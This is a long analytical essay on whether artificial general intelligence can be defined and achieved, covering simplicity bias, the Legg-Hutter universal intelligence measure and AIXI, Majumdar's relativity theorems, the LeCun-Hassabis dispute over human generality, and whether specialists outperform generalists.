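According to *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026), a preference for simple rules helps networks on data like their training data but is also the root cause of their failures on other data, because the simplest rule is often a shortcut. A network might learn to recognise cows by the grass around them and then miss a cow on a beach.

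### Is simplicity just another assumption?

One reply to the theorems is that the world is regular. This is an empirical claim, and the obvious evidence for it is that the world has been regular so far. In the eighteenth century, David Hume objected that this kind of reasoning uses the past to predict the future, which is the practice that needs defending.

Ebtekar and colleagues give Hume's objection a mathematical form. If every possible series of problems is equally likely, then solving some of them reveals nothing about the next one, so a learner can't acquire its first bias from experience. Evolution can't create one from nothing either. In their toy model, each creature has a fixed response to every number from 0 to 18. Each day brings one number, and only the creatures that respond by repeating it survive. After 4, 8 and 11 have come up on the first three days, every survivor gets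 those three right. But if the original population contained every possible set of responses in equal shares, only one survivor in 19 will get a new number right on the fourth day. They suggest that evolution on Earth had a better start because molecules form simple mechanisms more readily than complicated ones.

The meaning of "simple" is also unclear, because the length of a description depends on the language. A programming language could have a one-letter command for any sequence, however messy. Ebtekar and colleagues respond by measuring length relative to everything the learner already has access to, including all existing languages. They then prove that a rival method with the same access can do much better than Solomonoff induction only if the rival's own code contains extra information about the data. So if the world has no pattern, a bet on short programs will fail, but so will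 every other method anyone could have chosen. This is a good reason to make the bet, although the proof covers only the ideal method with unlimited computing power.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, are less satisfied with appeals to simplicity. Classical learning theory shows that if a learner chooses from a small enough set of rules, however complicated each rule is, its success on the training data is a good guide to its success on new data. But neural networks do not choose from a small set, as Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 when they gave images random labels and networks learned them almost perfectly. Many researchers now explain the success of networks on real data by a preference for individual rules that are simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues say that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity with success on new data, and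 that the word "simplicity" hides a substantive assumption.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), by contrast, holds that a rule that fits the data and has low complexity is guaranteed to work on new cases. The guarantee comes from a bound that Goldblum and colleagues also use. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new cases ≤ error in training + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

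where K is the length of the rule in bits and n is the number of training examples. For a rule of 1,000 bits and a million examples, the last term is about two percentage points at 99% confidence. The bound is correct, provided that new cases come from the same source as the training examples. But it would hold equally well in a language that gave the shortest names to the most bizarre rules, as long as someone fixed the language in advance. It also can't show that any short rule will fit the training data in the first place. That depends on the world, so Sterkenburg and colleagues are right that an assumption remains.

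This is a real gap in the justification of machine learning, but it doesn't help the limitation argument much, because people rely on the same assumption whenever they learn from experience.

A more practical difficulty is how much to assume, which *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) describes as a dilemma. The more regularities a designer builds into a method, the more efficient it is on problems that have them, but the fewer problems it covers and the greater the risk that the assumptions are wrong. The fixed guess of 0.73 and Laplace's rule are a small example. Solomonoff induction's breadth also makes it slower to learn, so a specialised method with a lot of built-in knowledge can gain a large lead before Solomonoff induction catches up.

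### What remains is a forecast

Richards's doubt that one system would ever handle protein folding, traffic, new materials and conversation is therefore a forecast that later systems can confirm or refute. All these tasks belong to the same regular world, so whether one system can handle them depends on how much structure they share and how well machines can exploit that structure.

*Response to Blake Richards* argues that the forecast leaves out what a general system would do about a skill it lacked. A capable person who needs to know how a protein folds can download AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, or, if no such program existed, could read up on the problem and try to invent one. Folding proteins and directing traffic may have almost nothing in common, but working out what kind of system could do each job, and then building it, takes many of the same abilities.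 The post asks whether the mathematician John von Neumann, as a young man given 30 years, a computing cluster and all the relevant literature, could build a leading protein-folding system. Its answer is only "maybe", but that is enough to show that Richards's list of unrelated tasks doesn't settle the matter.

Step 2 of the limitation argument still holds, since Putnam's construction defeats every computable predictor even in a computable world. Step 3 also holds, but only in the weak sense that every system has some limit. The theorems don't show that this limit affects any work people do. A system might fail only on patternless data and on sequences designed to defeat that particular machine. To show that the limit does affect human work, someone would have to name a task that people can do and explain why no machine could learn or otherwise exploit the regularities people rely on to do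 it.

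## Can general intelligence be defined without naming a range of tasks?

Most definitions of AGI refer to people, usually to what they can do or what they are paid to do. Critics can object that human tasks are an arbitrary choice. A definition that covered every environment, and still gave sensible scores to limited systems, would avoid this objection. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, contains the best-developed definition of this kind.

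### A score across every computable environment

In Legg and Hutter's set-up, the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward after each action. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as it can, but each environment has its own rule for what earns reward, so the same set-up can represent chess, a job or a game of guessing coin tosses. The total reward in any environment is at most 1.

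Their measure of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, and each extra bit halves the weight, as in Solomonoff induction.

The weights can't all be equal, because infinitely many equal weights would not add up to 1. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they think intelligence includes preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although the formula 2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next.

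Uneven weights also mean that the no-free-lunch theorems don't apply to the measure. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that some other theorem might limit how well computable agents can score, but they knew of none.

The measure ranks simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score because it can only play chess, and chess has a small weight. A crude learner that keeps count of which actions have led to reward after which observations scores higher, because it gains a little in a huge number of environments. Legg and Hutter were less sure that people would score very highly compared with some learning algorithms, because the brain is largely set up to process information from human senses.

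This measure gives human tasks no special weight. If the shortest description of a kitchen were 1,000 bits long, cooking perfectly in it would add at most 2^−1000 to an agent's score.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes a practical substitute. An exact definition can still be useful without an exact test. Legg and Hutter compare theirs to the definition of a random sequence, which is precise even though no series of checks can prove that a sequence is random.

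The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. It extends Solomonoff induction from predicting to acting. At each step, AIXI weights the environments that fit its history by simplicity and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. AIXI gets the top score because Legg and Hutter derived their measure from its equations, so the sum it maximises is the one they use to score agents.

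### The choice of language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so measuring K requires choosing a reference machine, which amounts to a programming language. The choice can change which agent scores higher. Suppose there are only two environments, and agents A and B score as follows.

| Agent | First environment | Second environment | Total with weights 3/4 and 1/4 | Total with weights 1/4 and 3/4 |
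| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.725 | 0.375 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

A is more intelligent in a language that describes the first environment more briefly, but switching to a language that describes the second more briefly makes B more intelligent without changing either agent.

Legg and Hutter knew about this problem but expected a switch between simple reference machines to make little difference to highly intelligent agents. One reason was that the switch changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This bound is reassuring for pure prediction, because Solomonoff induction makes only a limited number of extra mistakes in a different language.

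In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that agents have no such protection. A predictor sees what comes next regardless of its guess, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

Their main construction starts with any computable rule for acting, however bad. They add an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the rule but gives no reward forever after the agent breaks it. Then they choose a language in which this environment has a very short program. With that language, AIXI follows the rule unless it expects to earn almost nothing by doing so. Suppose "almost nothing" means 0.01 or less, and AIXI expects a reward of 0.3 from following the rule. It is about 99% sure that breaking the rule means no reward forever, so it expects less than 0.01 from breaking it. It never learns otherwise, because the punishing environment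 and the normal one look identical to an agent that obeys. If AIXI earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly, the rule could be to get only every third bit right, which would make AIXI do worse than random guessing.

AIXI with a badly chosen language can therefore score close to the minimum on Legg and Hutter's measure. If we change the measure's language instead, any computable agent can score close to the maximum, including one that does nothing.

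Leike and Hutter call these languages unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural" that would rule them out. The two discuss Markus Müller's 2010 attempt, which failed because the calculation it relied on has no solution. Requiring that programs translate between languages with only a few extra bits doesn't exclude the unnatural languages either. With a threshold of 0.01, any program for the ordinary machine runs on the bad one with just seven extra bits.

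Agents that explore more depend less on the language. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent acts for a while as if one randomly chosen hypothesis were true. Leike and Hutter warn that an agent using a known method guaranteed to succeed eventually has to try actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Even when an agent explores, its score still depends on how the measure weights environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects using simplicity to weight them.

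Some comparisons don't need weights. An agent that scored 0.95 and 0.85 in the two environments above would beat both A and B under any weighting. Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, ranks one system as more adaptable than another if it can complete all the same tasks and more. This leaves many pairs, such as A and B, unranked. Leike and Hutter proved that when all computable environments are included, no agent is at least as good as another in every environment and better in some. Wherever two agents would act differently, some environment rewards the first one's choice and punishes the second's. So agents can be compared without weights only over a limited range of environments, and the weights matter so much because the definition tries to include every environment.

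### Majumdar's theorems

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines an agent as AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a task distribution, a way of scoring and a budget of resources such as computing time. The agent must also meet nine conditions, which include learning new tasks, using tools and judging its own chances of success accurately. The most important condition for the theorems is breadth, which requires the agent to reach a pass mark with probability at least 1 − δ when tasks come from the chosen distribution, where δ is the permitted failure rate.

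Majumdar's first result is that no version of AGI is independent of the distribution over tasks. The proof puts all the weight on a task the agent does well, and then all of it on a task the agent does badly. For a finite list of tasks, an agent's lowest average over all possible distributions equals its score on its worst task. That is true, but an agent that passes every task on the list meets the breadth condition under every distribution, so the weights no longer matter, although someone still has to name the list.

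The second result, that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can stop an agent from being AGI, is too strong. A very small shift is enough only if the agent is already close to the failure limit, δ. Suppose δ is 5% and an agent fails 4% of tasks. Moving 2% of the weight to a task that the agent fails raises its failure rate to 0.98 × 4 + 2 = 5.92%, so it no longer qualifies. But an agent that fails none of the tasks that currently carry weight would still qualify after any shift of up to 5%. Majumdar's own proof requires a shift larger than δ.

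The average score is much more stable. If scores lie between 0 and 1, moving 2% of the weight can change the average by at most 0.02. An agent with an average of 0.9 would fall to 0.882 if the 2% went to a task on which it scored zero. The fragility therefore comes mostly from the pass mark, because a small shift in weight can change whether an agent passes without changing what it can do. Large shifts can change the average much more. If a company tests a system on exam questions and then uses it for office work, far more than 5% of the weight may move, and only evidence about the office work can show how well the system will do.

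A related theorem about robustness has a similar flaw. Majumdar's condition allows an agent to do noticeably worse on a small share of tasks when they change slightly, but the proof treats any such share above zero as a violation, so it works only if the permitted share is zero.

Majumdar also limits how far practice results can mislead. On average, the gap between an agent's score on n practice tasks and its expected score on new tasks from the same distribution is at most

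√(2I / n),

where I measures how much the trained agent's details reveal about which practice tasks it saw. If I is 50 and n is 10,000, the gap is at most 0.1. Majumdar presents this as a limit on transfer, but it is also a reason to trust results from many practice tasks. It doesn't cover tasks from a different distribution.

The remaining theorems are about testing. According to one, no finite sample of tasks can settle whether an agent qualifies under every possible distribution. This is a real difficulty in borderline cases, since telling a failure rate of 5.0% from one of 5.1% takes roughly 200,000 tasks. Clear cases need far fewer tasks. In a sample of 200, an agent that fails 20% of the time will fail about 40, while one that fails 5% of the time will fail about ten.

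Majumdar also derives from Rice's theorem that no program can read the code of any agent and always answer correctly whether it is AGI. The theorem rules out a perfect checker for any property of what programs do, except properties that all programs have or none have. It therefore also rules out a perfect checker for whether programs add correctly, but engineers still build calculators and verify that they work. The theorem also concerns programs that may run forever, whereas Majumdar's agents have to stay within a budget. If that budget limits their running time and the list of tasks is finite, a tester could in principle run an agent on every task.

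Majumdar concludes that schemes for self-improvement are ill-posed if they require an AI to certify that it is AGI. That seems right for those schemes, but an AI could also improve itself by checking whether each new version does better on particular tasks.

### Two definitions that name their range

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) accepts that intelligence depends on a range of tasks and builds his measure around that. He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what a system knew at the start, how much it practised and how different the new tasks were from the practice. If two systems start with the same knowledge and practise the same unfamiliar games for the same time, the one that ends up playing better is more intelligent by this definition.

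On this view, skill alone isn't enough for general intelligence, because developers can produce it with data or built-in knowledge. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. But it could play only a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of the public getting access, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it.

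Chollet limits the range to tasks that matter to humans. A fair test would assume only the knowledge that people seem to be born with, about objects, other agents, small numbers and basic geometry. Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale and calls universal intelligence an unsound goal, but he expects that engineers could in theory match and even exceed human generality. His measure is still partly arbitrary because, as Bennett points out, it uses Kolmogorov complexity and so also depends on the choice of machine.

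*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities based on a century of test results, and gives each a weight of 10%. The definition leaves out physical skills and specialised professional know-how, and it compares machines with one educated person, not with the combined knowledge of educated people.

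GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics, reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates this approach highly for specifying exactly whom it compares machines with, but finds the definition unclear about whether a system may rely on prompting.

The equal weights are a choice, and changing them changes the score. If memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to about 51%. How the scores are combined matters more. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that strength in mathematics shouldn't make up for having no long-term memory. GPT-5's ordinary average in that paper is 58%, but it falls to 24% when Fourati averages over a series of stricter formulas in which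 weak areas pull the total down more. Naming a range of tasks therefore still leaves open how to weight and combine the scores, but those choices are explicit, and anyone who disagrees with them can recalculate.

### Too much or too little

Goldfeder and colleagues reject all three definitions, Legg and Hutter's as infeasible and the other two as inconsistent. No definition could pass both tests, because one that covers all tasks would be rejected as infeasible and one that covers only some would be rejected as inconsistent, which suggests that something is wrong with the tests.

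Legg and Hutter's measure is a scale on which every agent has a score, so one agent can score higher than another even though AIXI's score is out of reach. People who call the measure infeasible mistake it for a requirement to do well in every environment. The better objections are that nobody can calculate the measure and that it depends on the programming language used to describe the environments.

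The charge of inconsistency assumes that "general" means "universal", which it rarely does in ordinary use. A general hospital treats a wide range of conditions but sends some patients elsewhere. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) takes a better way to judge definitions from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that a precise replacement for a vague everyday word is neither right nor wrong, only more or less satisfactory. The replacement should be close to ordinary use, exact, useful to science and simple. For example, zoologists' definition of "fish" excludes whales, which many people once called fish, but it is more useful to science. Chen uses these criteria to argue for a definition based on prediction, and considers existing definitions too centred on humans. Still, Hendrycks and colleagues' definition does well on exactness, and it is closer to what most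 people mean by general intelligence than a sum over all computable environments is.

### Relative but real

General intelligence probably can't be defined without naming a range of tasks, at least if the definition must rank agents without relying on an arbitrary choice. Legg and Hutter came closest, but their choice of language for describing environments largely determines how much each task counts, much as a list of tasks does in other definitions.

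That doesn't make general intelligence unreal. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs in amounts that are harmless to people. Whether it is poisonous depends on who eats it and how much, but its effect on the dog is a fact. Chollet compares general intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to do well at other sports, so it makes sense to call someone generally fit, even though no one could survive on the surface of Venus.

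A more serious worry is that anyone could call a system general by picking a convenient range of tasks. A chess program can handle a huge number of positions, so its makers could call it general over chess. We can answer this worry by comparing ranges. A system that plays chess equally well and also translates and keeps accounts has an objectively wider range, because its range includes the chess program's. The tasks that people do also provide a standard that no developer chose to make a product look good.

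Majumdar argues that claims to have built AGI are undefined, not false, if they don't specify a task distribution, and calls AGI timelines "category errors" for the same reason. If that is right, the claim that AGI is impossible is also undefined until someone names the tasks. If the tasks are those a well-educated adult can do, the claim is a prediction about what engineers will achieve, and none of these theorems supports it.

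## Are human beings general, and does the answer matter?

LeCun claims that people are not general either, which seems to undermine any definition of AGI that uses them as the standard. Hassabis publicly disputed the claim in December 2025.

### The exchange

LeCun made the "complete BS" remark on a podcast, The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), published on 15 December. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," he said, as The Decoder reported. His main example was chess, which he said people "suck" at because looking many moves ahead takes more speed and memory than a brain has. He also brought up Moravec's paradox, the observation that some tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and the reverse. Computers had been able to do calculus for decades, he said, but robots still couldn't do what any cat can.

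Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from. But he wrote that brains are "in fact extremely general", because they and today's large AI models are "approximate Turing Machines", which in theory can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. As for chess, he found it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented the game at all.

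LeCun answered that time and memory are limited in practice, and supported this by counting how few visual tasks a brain could ever perform. In February 2026, Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues replied to Hassabis at more length. They take him to mean that people can adapt to any computable task given enough time and resources, and they say people can't do that either. They doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine. But they think this hardly matters, because with finite memory, time and attention "we handle only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

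### Counting visual tasks

The nerve from one eye to the brain has about a million fibres. Suppose each is either on or off. With three fibres there would be 2^3 = 8 possible images. A yes-or-no task, such as deciding whether the image shows a cat, would assign a yes or a no to each of the eight, so there would be 2^8 = 256 possible tasks. With a million fibres there would be 2^1,000,000 images and 2^(2^1,000,000) tasks.

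LeCun's figure for the brain is 3.2 × 10^15 bits, or 32 bits for each of 100 trillion connections between nerve cells. If those bits fully describe a brain, there are at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) different brains, so all possible brains together could perform at most that many tasks.

The figures are good enough for the argument. Thirty-two bits might record how strong a connection is, but recording which of roughly 100 billion cells it leads to would take another 37. The total should therefore be about twice as large, but this makes no difference, because 2^1,000,000 has 301,030 digits and 3.2 × 10^15 has only 16. LeCun had made the same argument in an earlier interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*, where the transcript gives the number of tasks as 2^1,000,000. That is the number of images. If it were the number of tasks, the argument would fail, since the limit for the brain would be far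 above it.

But the same calculation applies to every finite system. The observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms. A computer that stored a million bits in each of them would have 10^86 bits, and it too could perform almost none of the 2^(2^1,000,000) tasks. So the count can't show that people are narrow compared with anything else, including the machines that LeCun expects to surpass them.

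The number of tasks that a system could be set up to perform also doesn't tell us much about its ability. Suppose a memory device stores one yes-or-no answer for each of the first 3.2 × 10^15 images, in some fixed order, and answers no to all the others. Depending on what someone stored in it, the device could perform exactly 2^(3.2 × 10^15) different tasks, as many as LeCun allows the brain, but it couldn't recognise a cat in a new photograph.

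Almost all the tasks that brains can't perform are tasks that nobody could set. Nearly every one is a table with 2^1,000,000 entries and no description much shorter than the table itself. There isn't enough matter to write it down, so no one could ask for it or check the answers. LeCun more or less grants this. In the interview he joked that the only integers that aren't random are those people can write down, and he said that people seem general because they are general over everything they can apprehend. If they are, they are general over a very broad range.

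Some tasks might still be beyond human understanding without being random. LeCun's example is a gas. Physicists describe it with a few numbers, such as pressure and temperature, and ignore the position and speed of each molecule. He thinks it quite possible that the molecules move in a strongly structured way that people are not wired to perceive. If so, a machine that could perceive it might do useful things that people can't. This is a good reason to doubt that people can find every pattern. But we can't use the count to estimate how many they miss, because it includes random tables as well as hidden patterns.

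### What Turing machines can learn

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed table of rules. Some Turing machines can run any program written on the tape. A patient person with enough paper could do the same.

LeCun's count is irrelevant if memory is unlimited, because a machine with enough memory could look up the answers to any of his visual tasks. Hassabis and LeCun therefore don't contradict each other on this point, since Hassabis is describing what a brain could do without practical limits and LeCun is describing what it can do with them.

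But Hassabis's standard is very easy to meet. Any cheap programmable computer could run every program if it had unlimited memory, and nobody thinks this makes it intelligent. Running a program is also much easier than discovering one. Hassabis wrote that a general system can learn anything computable. If that means working out any computable pattern from data, it is false. For any computable predictor, Putnam's construction produces a computable sequence that the predictor gets wrong every time. More time and memory wouldn't help, because the construction already lets the predictor use as much of both as its program needs.

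LeCun's count implies that no finite system is general, while Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines implies that almost every computer is. Neither helps much in deciding how general people are. That depends on how wide a range of tasks they can learn with the time and memory they have, and how this range compares with that of other animals and machines.

### The brain and the person

LeCun's interview contains a better argument than the count. He imagined cutting someone's optic nerve in infancy and reconnecting the fibres in a random but fixed order. The brain would receive the same information, but signals from neighbouring points in the world would arrive far apart in the visual cortex, where cells connect mostly to other cells nearby. LeCun is certain that the child would never learn to see as well as other people.

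Nobody has done this to a child, but it is a fair example of specialisation. Someone could set the task, since the new order of the fibres takes only about 2.3 megabytes to write down, and the example gives a reason why a brain would do badly at it. How badly is less clear, because Goldblum and colleagues found that image networks still predicted well when trained on tables in which neighbouring entries were unrelated. A preference for local patterns therefore need not prevent a system from learning other kinds.

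An adult engineer could also get around the problem. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so fibres that tend to be on at the same time probably come from neighbouring parts of the eye. A computer could use this to put the signals back in their original order. Even if the visual cortex can't change its wiring, people can use the rest of their intelligence to compensate.

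Chollet and Yudkowsky had a similar disagreement in 2017 about octopuses. In an essay that MIRI quotes at length, Chollet wrote that an octopus's intelligence is specialised in "the problem of being an octopus", just as a human's is in being human. He asked whether a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would ever learn to use its eight limbs, or even survive more than a few days. Human brains come prepared for hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes in a head that moves.

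Yudkowsky replied that nobody knows. The motor cortex, which controls movement, might be like the coin predictor that always gives heads a probability of 0.73. Or it might be like Laplace's rule with a head start, as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. That rule also begins at 0.73, but it updates with each flip. If the coin lands heads 7% of the time, the rule's estimate falls to about 13% after a thousand flips and below 8% after ten thousand. A brain that expects hands might likewise adapt to tentacles eventually, even if it takes a long time.

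Yudkowsky argued that people are not limited to what their motor cortex can learn. He expected that people at a console could learn to control an octopus-like robot, much as they learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes. They could also use Chollet's library, Keras, to train a neural network to control the arms.

Yudkowsky's Moon example supports the same point. Human bodies are hardly better suited to a vacuum than octopuses' are, and astronauts survived only because their suits maintained Earth-like conditions. An octopus could have gone too, in a tank of seawater, but people would have had to build the tank, which evolution had not prepared them to do.

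An octopus is presumably much better than a person at controlling eight soft arms at once, so neither species can do everything the other can. But people can do a far wider range of tasks on almost any list that wasn't chosen to favor octopuses.

### Playing chess and building a chess computer

LeCun is right that people are bad at chess compared with computers. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he points out that a $30 gadget can beat most people. Goldfeder and colleagues ask whether Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best human player ever, is "actually any good at chess", and conclude that he isn't. In their view, people call him good only because they compare him with other people.

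This shows that people are limited in how well they can do one task, but not that they can do only a few tasks, since someone could be mediocre at a thousand different jobs. People also designed the $30 gadget, and if we count what they can achieve with tools they have made, they play chess far better than Carlsen does.

Hassabis answered that people invented chess and the Boeing 747. Inventing games and machines is better evidence of breadth than playing any one game well, though it doesn't rebut the claim that people play chess badly. But chess took centuries to reach its present form, and thousands of people worked on the 747. These are achievements of many people who could write things down and build on each other's work, and an individual brain is much less general than such a group.

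In *Response to Blake Richards*, Steven Byrnes puts the ability to build things at the centre of general intelligence. He imagines giving the young John von Neumann jobs from Richards's list, starting with protein folding. He also asks whether von Neumann could build a first-rate robot traffic guard, given 30 years, a robotics laboratory and money for technicians, or a factory for new materials, given money for land and staff. Byrnes answers "maybe" each time. He adds that successful company founders have had to work out how to do a similar variety of things.

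Byrnes takes "general" to mean "not specific", as in "in general, Boston has nice weather". On this reading, people can be general even if they do one task badly, just as the claim about Boston can be true even if it rains one day.

His examples are thought experiments about an exceptionally able man with decades to spare, so they provide little evidence about what a typical person could do. But people have worked out how to do a huge variety of things they did not evolve to do, which is strong evidence that skill at working things out carries over from one field to another.

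Goldfeder and colleagues are closer to this view than their rejection of the word "general" suggests. They discuss the idea that humanity is general because people can specialise in medicine, mathematics, plumbing or chess. They say this resembles the adaptable intelligence they want researchers to build, but object that people adapt well only within a limited range. LeCun also seems to value the ability that Byrnes describes. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, LeCun sees real intelligence as the ability to solve new problems without prior training, and quotes a line based on the psychologist Jean Piaget: "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know."

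### Does a society of specialists count?

In the interview, Richards raised the possibility that an AI could work like a society, which is fairly good at both art and science because it can call on different people who are good at each. Richards wondered how far anyone would call that an AGI. Byrnes answered that he "would absolutely 100% call that an AGI". For example, if an AI as able as von Neumann couldn't write good advertisements, it could train another AI to be like the advertising executive David Ogilvy.

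Whether a collection of specialists counts as general should depend on whether it can add new ones. Twenty specialized programs and a switchboard can do only twenty kinds of job. A system that can detect when none of its programs is suitable, and then build another, is not limited to a fixed set. Human societies can do this because people notice which skills are missing and train for them.

If AGI has to be a single system, someone might object that a society is made up of many systems. MIRI's reply to Chollet argues that this makes little practical difference, because a hundred agents that pursue goals coherently have the same effects on the world as one agent that does.

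*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* accepts that people with computers, and people in organisations, are closer to being general than individuals are. But it points out that institutions have blind spots of their own, for reasons such as bad incentives, and suggests that these may be symptoms of how hard it is to make intelligence more general. That is possible, but bad incentives can also make people fail when they know what to do.

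### What test scores show

Psychologists have their own notion of general intelligence. People who score above average on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to score above average on others, such as mental rotation or arithmetic. Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904 and attributed it to a general factor, g, which statisticians calculate from the correlations between tests.

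g describes differences between people, and it can be strong even in a group whose members can do only one thing, such as a group of chess programs. A strong g therefore doesn't prove that people have general intelligence.

| Program | Openings | Endgames | Puzzles | Translating French |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 40 | 45 | 50 | 0 |
| Medium | 60 | 60 | 65 | 0 |
| Fast | 80 | 85 | 85 | 0 |

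Scores on any two of the chess tests correlate above 0.98, so a single factor, probably speed, accounts for nearly all the differences between the programs. None of the three programs can translate a word of French, but this doesn't affect the factor, because they all score the same on a French test, so there is no difference for the factor to explain.

Human test scores can't reveal a task at which everyone fails. They also barely reflect abilities that nearly everyone has, such as recognising faces or understanding ordinary speech, though these are among the most impressive things that brains do. If everyone's scores on every test fell by ten points, people would be less capable but the correlations between tests would be the same. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* calls g a misnomer because it refers to a correlation between human abilities, not to competence in all domains.

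Still, the correlations are evidence that very different mental tasks depend partly on something in common. That could be one underlying ability, many smaller ones that each contribute to several tests, or influences such as health and schooling that affect all of them. We can't tell which from the correlations alone.

### What depends on the answer

Whether people count as general makes no difference to whether machines will match them. LeCun thinks people aren't general, but he told Manyika that machines will without question one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, including science. "So it's the word *general* that I just don't agree with," he said. A comment in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* calls this kind of purely terminological complaint reasonable.

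Whether human beings are general matters more to how far machines might surpass people. LeCun's evidence that people are specialised is mostly a list of things that computers do better, such as playing chess, symbolic integration and calculating logarithm tables. If human abilities reflect what our ancestors happened to need, there is no reason to expect machines to stop improving at the human level. People who doubt AGI because humans are specialised should therefore be more open to the possibility of superhuman machines.

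The answer could also affect how hard it is to build a machine that matches human abilities. If human breadth depends on many inherited mechanisms for seeing, moving and dealing with other people, engineers may have to find a substitute for each one. If it comes mostly from a flexible way of learning, finding that method could give a machine most of the same breadth. Goldfeder and colleagues lean towards the first view, describing the brain as "a system of systems". Byrnes leans towards the second and estimates that well over 90% of the brain's volume is devoted to learning during a person's lifetime. But volume is a poor guide to importance, since a small inherited part could strongly influence what the rest learns.

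## Does a specialist always beat a generalist?

Even if a broad system is possible, its breadth might make it bad at every job. The limitation argument would then regain much of its force, because a machine that did far worse than specialists at everything would hardly deserve the name AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues make the fullest case that specialists outperform generalists.

The argument draws partly on biology and economics. An animal that can live in many habitats has traits suited to each, but never the ideal combination for any one of them. Firms that fall short of their competitors disappear. Proponents expect AI to follow the same pattern, because the developer of a specialist can put all of a system's capacity and computing power into one task. Their main example is AlphaFold, which was designed and trained specifically to predict protein structures and was far more accurate than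 earlier methods. They think it "highly unlikely" that an AI that both predicted protein structures and folded laundry would beat a specialist at either task.

Markets also reward generalists, though. A phone is a worse camera than a good camera, but most people carry only the phone.

### What breadth costs

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that each task's share of a finite energy supply shrinks as tasks are added, but their argument leaves out learning that serves many tasks at once. Suppose every task needs 100 units of shared learning, such as learning to read, and 1 unit of its own. Ten specialists need 10 × 101 = 1,010 units, because each has to learn to read. One generalist that learns all ten tasks needs 100 + 10 = 110. With a thousand tasks, the specialists need 101,000 units and the generalist 1,100.

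A specialist could still outperform the generalist at its own task. If a developer spent 110 units on a single task, 100 would go to the shared learning and 10 to the task itself, ten times what the generalist spends on it. Whether that produces a better system depends on how much the extra practice helps.

If ten tasks share nothing and each needs 101 units of its own, ten specialists need 1,010 units in total, and so does one generalist. A generalist therefore needs more than a full set of specialists only if the tasks interfere with each other.

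A specialist sometimes beats a generalist. Training changes the adjustable numbers in a network to reduce its errors, and two tasks can require opposite changes to the same number. Suppose a network has only one such number, w, and its errors on two tasks are (w − 1)² and (w + 1)². Training on the first task alone would bring w to 1, and training on the second alone would bring it to −1, each with no error on the task it was trained for. Training on both equally brings w to 0, where the error on each task is 1. Goldfeder and colleagues call this kind of harm "negative transfer" and say it happens when tasks compete for space in a network or impose conflicting changes on it.

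In this example, a second adjustable number would solve the problem, as long as the input identified the task. The network could then use 1 for the first task and −1 for the second. So interference should be worst in networks that are small for the number of tasks, or that get unclear instructions. Goldfeder and colleagues base their account of interference on a 2017 review and give no figures for today's much larger models.

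### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI as a goal with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can adapt to outperform people at any human task. They would measure it by how quickly an agent learns new skills.

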